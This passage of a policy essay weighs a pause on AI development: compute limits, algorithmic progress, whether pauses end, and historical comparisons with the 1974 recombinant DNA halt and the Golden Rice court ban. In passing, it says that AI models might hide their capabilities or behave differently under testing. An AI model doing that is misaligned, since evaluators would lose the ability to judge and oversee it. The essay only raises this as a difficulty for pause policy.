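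If it worked, a narrow pause might even speed up science for a few years. AI labs now spend huge sums on automating AI research, and some of that money and computing power could go to biology or materials instead. The labs can also outbid scientists for chips, and would have more reason to do so if their AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. However, many investors are presumably paying for the prospect of superintelligence, and might pay much less for a better protein model.

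### Limits on computing power

Broad pauses usually limit computing power, because chips are easier to detect than ideas. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations for one training run, which would take 10,000 of the best chips of 2024 nine or ten months. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above that threshold, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure.

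On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on larger runs would not have stopped most of them. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on outside estimates could have punished a company that was obeying the rule. This is a good argument for giving inspectors access to the company's records.

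A fixed limit also becomes weaker every year. Ho and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers stop and somebody else carries on in secret with 10% of their computing power, that developer needs a tenfold improvement in algorithms to match them. This is 3.3 halvings, which would take a little over two years at the eight-month rate.

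| Share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

The bottom row roughly represents someone with eight chips, who could do about 10²³ operations in a year, a thousandth of 10²⁶. So even Yudkowsky and Soares's very strict limit would last only about seven years if algorithms kept improving at the 2024 rate, which explains why they also want to ban algorithm research.

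Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would work on them and experiments need chips too. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the total number of chips a company can use would slow its search for better algorithms, while a limit on single training runs would still let it run thousands of smaller experiments. Help from AI, however, could speed up algorithmic progress.

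A pause could also limit capabilities directly. The letter set the limit at GPT-4, and Jakub Pachocki's scheme would measure capability by how well models compress text. Better algorithms can't get around this kind of limit. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a company could break the rule by accident, and a model might also hide what it can do.

### Whether a pause would end

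Critics of a pause argued in 2023 that it could easily become permanent. Governments might write it into law out of a general fear of AI, as many did when they banned human cloning and gene editing in embryos. Some critics also feared that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

Gene editing in embryos is a better comparison than cloning, because hardly anyone would benefit from a cloned person and a great many people would benefit from better medicine. Embryo editing might prevent some inherited diseases, and most countries with rules on it still forbid using it to start a pregnancy.

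Some people want a pause with no fixed end. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would hopefully last decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on making people more intelligent, or governments would strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. People who fear a permanent pause can reasonably cite that last possibility.

According to wolajacy, a pause would lead to a long AI winter because only two forces drive AI forward, Moore's law and growing investment, and a pause would leave only the first. But Kaplan names a third force, better algorithms, and says it has mattered most, which is a problem for this argument. Published algorithms remain available after investors leave. However, companies pay most of the people who invent new ones, so a collapse in investment would still slow progress.

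Katja Grace finds it hard to understand the worry that AI development would never restart after a pause. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want you to put it out, in case they can never get warm again. She also sees no reason to think that people in the future will be less able to decide for themselves.

History mostly supports Grace's view that people would restart AI. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. But those downturns lasted years, and a seventy-year-old hoping for a treatment may not live that long. So even if Grace is right, wolajacy could still be right that many people now alive would miss the benefits.

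Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views here, by contrast doubts that countries could keep up a pause for several decades even if they wanted to. Too many people could build dangerous AI, a new government might withdraw from the agreement, and secret work on algorithms is very hard to detect. He thinks a large coalition could maintain a pause based on limits to computing power for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

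Getting countries to join may be easier than people assume. Carlsmith gives an example with two rivals:

- If your rival builds superintelligence first, there is a 60% risk of extinction. If you build it first, the risk is 50%, so you would rather race than let your rival win.
- If your rival waits and you race, the risk is also 50%. If you both wait, it falls to 10%, so you would rather wait too.

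Here each country wants to do what the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race whatever its rival did. Trust therefore matters a great deal. Some leaders of AI companies talk this way. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. The reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side will race regardless.

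Restarting AI development could be harder than stopping it. A national regulator can review a company's safety evidence and keep its secrets, but under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would expect the inspectors to leak its best algorithms to the other. Carlsmith worries that countries might therefore have to share their secrets or give up on jointly approving new models, and he has no firm solution. Such a deadlock seems more likely to cause a very long pause than people forgetting about AI, although it could also end with one side leaving the agreement.

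Carlsmith also objects to very high standards for ending a pause, such as a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. Other dangers, including war and engineered pandemics, continue during a pause, and eventually waiting longer does more harm than good. The Statement on Superintelligence may have this weakness, since it requires broad scientific consensus and does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached it. Carlsmith would prefer developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, with room to adjust the standard if secret projects are catching up.

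The fear of tyranny is harder to answer. To be confident that nobody is secretly improving algorithms, governments would need a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith himself calls extremely scary. Monitoring chips is much less intrusive, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A three-year pause could probably rely on chip monitoring alone, while a thirty-year pause would need much more surveillance. An agreement that expires unless its members renew it would reduce the danger and make a pause less likely to become permanent through neglect.

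Pauses by single companies avoid most of these problems. Under the conditional pause that Irving defends, a company resumes training if its stopping does not lead others to stop. This kind of pause needs no foreign inspectors or world authority, but it is hard to tell when the condition has failed. A rival may hint that it will pause, or slow down a little, and the company would have to act on that ambiguous evidence while it fell behind. Irving says companies rarely act on such evidence.

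## Two earlier restrictions: gene splicing and Golden Rice

Some people fear that a pause on AI would never end. Two earlier restrictions on genetic engineering turned out differently from each other. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with spliced DNA, and they resumed them about seven months later under new rules. Golden Rice, a crop meant to save poor children from blindness and death, has existed as a prototype since 1999, but in December 2025 a court order still barred Philippine farmers from growing it.

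### The halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. They usually put this DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off.

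In April 1974 Berg gathered a small committee at MIT, and that July the group published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or a new ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

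They asked scientists to think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They wanted the halt to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

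Everyone seems to have complied with the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compares it to an attempt in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. That attempt was less successful because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

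In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced most of the halt with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred one such strain, which could not grow without a chemical absent from the human gut. In June 1976 the NIH issued similar guidelines for the research it funded.

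Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times after that, until most experiments needed no special approval.

### What the halt delayed

Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech two years after signing the letter. The company made human insulin in bacteria in August 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in October 1982. The original halt can't have delayed the drug much, because it did not cover this kind of experiment.

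The 1976 guidelines caused more trouble. A team in San Francisco put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results and repeat the work. A Harvard team went to a former germ-warfare laboratory in England to try to make human insulin, because almost no other laboratory met the strictest standard. Genentech avoided that standard by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells.

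The halt and the guidelines together probably delayed human insulin by less than two years. Few people would have died of even a two-year delay, because most diabetics could still use insulin from pigs and cows, as they had since the 1920s.

The participants disagreed about whether the restriction was worth it. Berg thought that the scientists had won the public's trust by acting first. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. James Watson, who had also signed the letter, soon regretted it and came to think the danger was imaginary. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists discussed laboratory accidents but left out biological weapons, and that competition and commercial pressure helped to loosen the rules.

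As far as anyone can tell, Watson was right about the danger. But nobody had good evidence of that in 1974, and delaying two kinds of experiment by a few months was a small sacrifice to start gathering it.

### A rice with added vitamin A

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five lacked vitamin A, and that the deficiency blinded between 250,000 and 500,000 of them each year. More than half of those who went blind died within a year. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, but rice plants make beta-carotene only in their leaves. Golden Rice has two added genes that restart beta-carotene production in the grain and colour it yellow.

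Greenpeace objected in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day. That was roughly right for the first version, which contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Three kilograms would contain 4,800 micrograms, and if the body turned one-twelfth of that into vitamin A, a common assumption at the time, the child would get 400 micrograms, about a day's requirement. But later versions contained up to 35 micrograms per gram, so as little as 137 grams would be enough. The child would also get some vitamin A from other food.

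Safety agencies in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States approved the rice, and in 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow planting, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops. Farmers harvested more than 100 tons. At 60 grams per child a day, that would feed at most about 4,600 children for a year, so the programme was still tiny.

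In October 2022 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Philippine farmers and scientists, petitioned the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice. The court issued a writ and sent the case to the Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals ordered a halt to commercial planting and field tests until "all safety, health and legal issues have been addressed", in the words of the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. The order also covered an insect-resistant eggplant.

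The government's rice institute, PhilRice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December that the court was still reviewing the decision and that government projects to distribute the crops had also stopped.

In April 2026 the Philippines approved another genetically modified rice from PhilRice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG wants that rice suspended too, Davao Today reports in *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). MASIPAG argues that malnutrition comes from poverty, which new seeds do not cure, and that farmers may fall into debt buying corporate seed. The first point is true but is no reason to refuse the rice, since poor families need nutrients in the meantime. The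 second doesn't fit this case well, because PhilRice, a public body, owns the rice.

### How many life years did the delay cost?

Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over roughly a decade because of the delay to Golden Rice. If all of those years were lost through the deaths of children who would otherwise have lived 65 more years, that is about 2,150 deaths a year.

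In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, a government can approve Golden Rice now or wait. The health benefits rise slowly at first as farmers adopt the seed, then quickly, then level off. The government also fears some further cost, and expects to learn at an unknown date whether that fear is justified. For India, they calculate that the feared cost would have to be at least $199 million a year for waiting to be rational. They infer this figure from the government's decision to wait, so it is not evidence that anyone would have lost that much.

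The weakest part is the starting date. Wesseler and Zilberman count from about 2002, when people expected the first commercial varieties. But the only version then was the one people would have had to eat 3 kilograms of a day. The much richer grain came in 2005, and breeders then had to cross it into local varieties. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led this work, said that its rice had yielded less in field trials than the varieties farmers already liked. Indian researchers later found that the added DNA had landed in one of the plant's own genes and stunted the plant, so the breeders had to switch to another version.

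The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover concluded in 2016 that Golden Rice was late mainly because it was not ready, and that activists had little to do with the delay. If it could not have been ready before 2012, opposition to the rice accounts for almost none of the 1.4 million years.

Wesseler and Zilberman can reply that regulation caused some of the technical delay. Regulators approve each insertion of new DNA separately, so breeders had to commit to one early, and a bad choice set them back years. In *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016), they answered their critics and kept their main conclusion, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

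A more recent rough estimate puts the worldwide loss over twenty years at 106,000 children's lives and 7 to 12 million healthy years. That also looks too high, because it implies that Golden Rice would have prevented about 5,300 deaths a year. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes only around 17,000 deaths to vitamin A deficiency in 2021, so Golden Rice would have had to prevent almost a third of that year's total, though the totals were higher in earlier years.

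People also have to want to eat yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults, who were more willing to eat it if they had reliable information and expected to find it in shops. Affordable prices would matter too. The survey can't show how many families would buy the rice regularly.

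The harm caused by the opposition is therefore probably well below the published figures, at least for the first decade. The court's part in the delay since 2024 is easier to see, because farmers were already growing the rice when the judges stopped them.

### Why one halt ended sooner

| | Gene splicing, 1974 | Golden Rice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Planting and field tests of the crop |
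| Who decided | Scientists in the field | Judges, at the request of opponents |
| When it should end | After an evaluation of the hazards or better containment, with a meeting planned within months | When all safety, health and legal issues have been addressed, with no date |
| Evidence during the halt | Laboratory tests could continue | No new field tests |

The scientists in 1974 wanted to get back to work, which surely helped. But outsiders have also imposed short halts. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. It asked a panel of ordinary residents for advice and let the work resume the following February with extra safeguards.

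In December 2015, the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field tests and new permits for genetically engineered crops until the government replaced its rules. The government wrote new rules, and the court reversed its decision in August 2016, as ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016) reports.

In both of these cases, someone could end the halt by completing a specific piece of work. But the 2024 judges wanted "full scientific certainty" about the effects of Golden Rice, which no experiment can provide, because even a thousand harmless harvests would not prove that the next one will be harmless. The ban on field tests also keeps PhilRice from collecting some of the evidence that might reassure the court. The condition for ending a halt therefore seems to matter more than who imposes it.

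A narrow halt does less harm than a broad one, but it isn't always shorter. The Court of Appeals at first also blocked new applications for every other genetically modified crop. Even MASIPAG and Greenpeace asked it to change this part, because Philippine animal feed depends on imported modified corn and soya. The Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs* reports that the judges removed it four months later, on the grounds that the other applicants had not had a hearing. The ban on Golden Rice stayed. Feed companies notice a soya shortage at once, but the parents of a child with a weak immune system may never learn that a different rice could have helped.

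### Is AI just the latest exception?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should be very reluctant to block a new technology, even a risky one. In *This time is always different* (Hanson, 2026), he argues that the opponents of each big change had often welcomed earlier ones and could explain why the new one was an exception. They sometimes blocked the change in their own region, and on average the region suffered. Hanson says AI is unprecedented in some ways, but so were most of the earlier changes, so he would need concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad.

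*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* adds that this one exception could become enormous. If AI comes to drive nearly all economic growth, stopping it would be like stopping electricity in 1880. This comparison is a good argument against a long pause but a weaker one against a short pause. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and a seven-month halt would have delayed it until 1883.

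Hanson also says that no committee with the power to delay a change until it seems good has ever waited and then allowed it, and that such bodies typically "just blocked change indefinitely". The 1974 halt is a counterexample to the first claim, because the NIH's advisory committee helped write strict rules and then loosened them after looking at the evidence. One case doesn't refute the second claim, which is about what typically happens, and Golden Rice fits Hanson's description much better.

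One reply to Hanson is that his evidence comes from regions that blocked a technology, not from a global pause. A region that blocks a technology may do badly partly because its rivals get ahead. That could not happen if everyone stopped, so the regional record may overstate the harm of a global pause. But when one country blocks a technology, people there can see what they are missing by looking at other countries. Under a global pause they could not make that comparison, so they would find it harder to notice that the pause had become a mistake.

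Golden Rice comes close to a global restriction in this respect. No country has grown it widely for long enough to compare the health of children who eat it with that of children who don't, so people argue about models instead. Even when another country has grown a crop for years, its experience may not prevent a court from blocking it. Farmers in Bangladesh have grown the insect-resistant eggplant since 2014, but the Philippine court still blocked it.

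Hanson also objects that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. In 1974 biologists could study the danger with weakened bacteria and a few mice. AI researchers could study existing models during a pause, but those models might not have the abilities that make later ones dangerous. Unlike bacteria, they may also behave differently when they are being tested. An AI pause would therefore probably have to last longer than seven months to produce equally convincing evidence, and it would need a condition for ending it that researchers could realistically meet.

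The two biological cases are also easier to judge than a pause on AI because people already understood the main benefits. Doctors had treated diabetes with insulin for half a century before 1974, and they knew what vitamin A does long before anyone modified rice. Nobody can do Wesseler and Zilberman's calculation for a medicine that no human has thought of. This matters little for a short halt, since a seven-month halt delays a discovery by about seven months whether or not anyone foresaw it. But if a halt on AI lasted for decades, people who wanted to end it could not name the cure they were missing, whereas supporters of Golden Rice can point to the vitamin and the children who need it.
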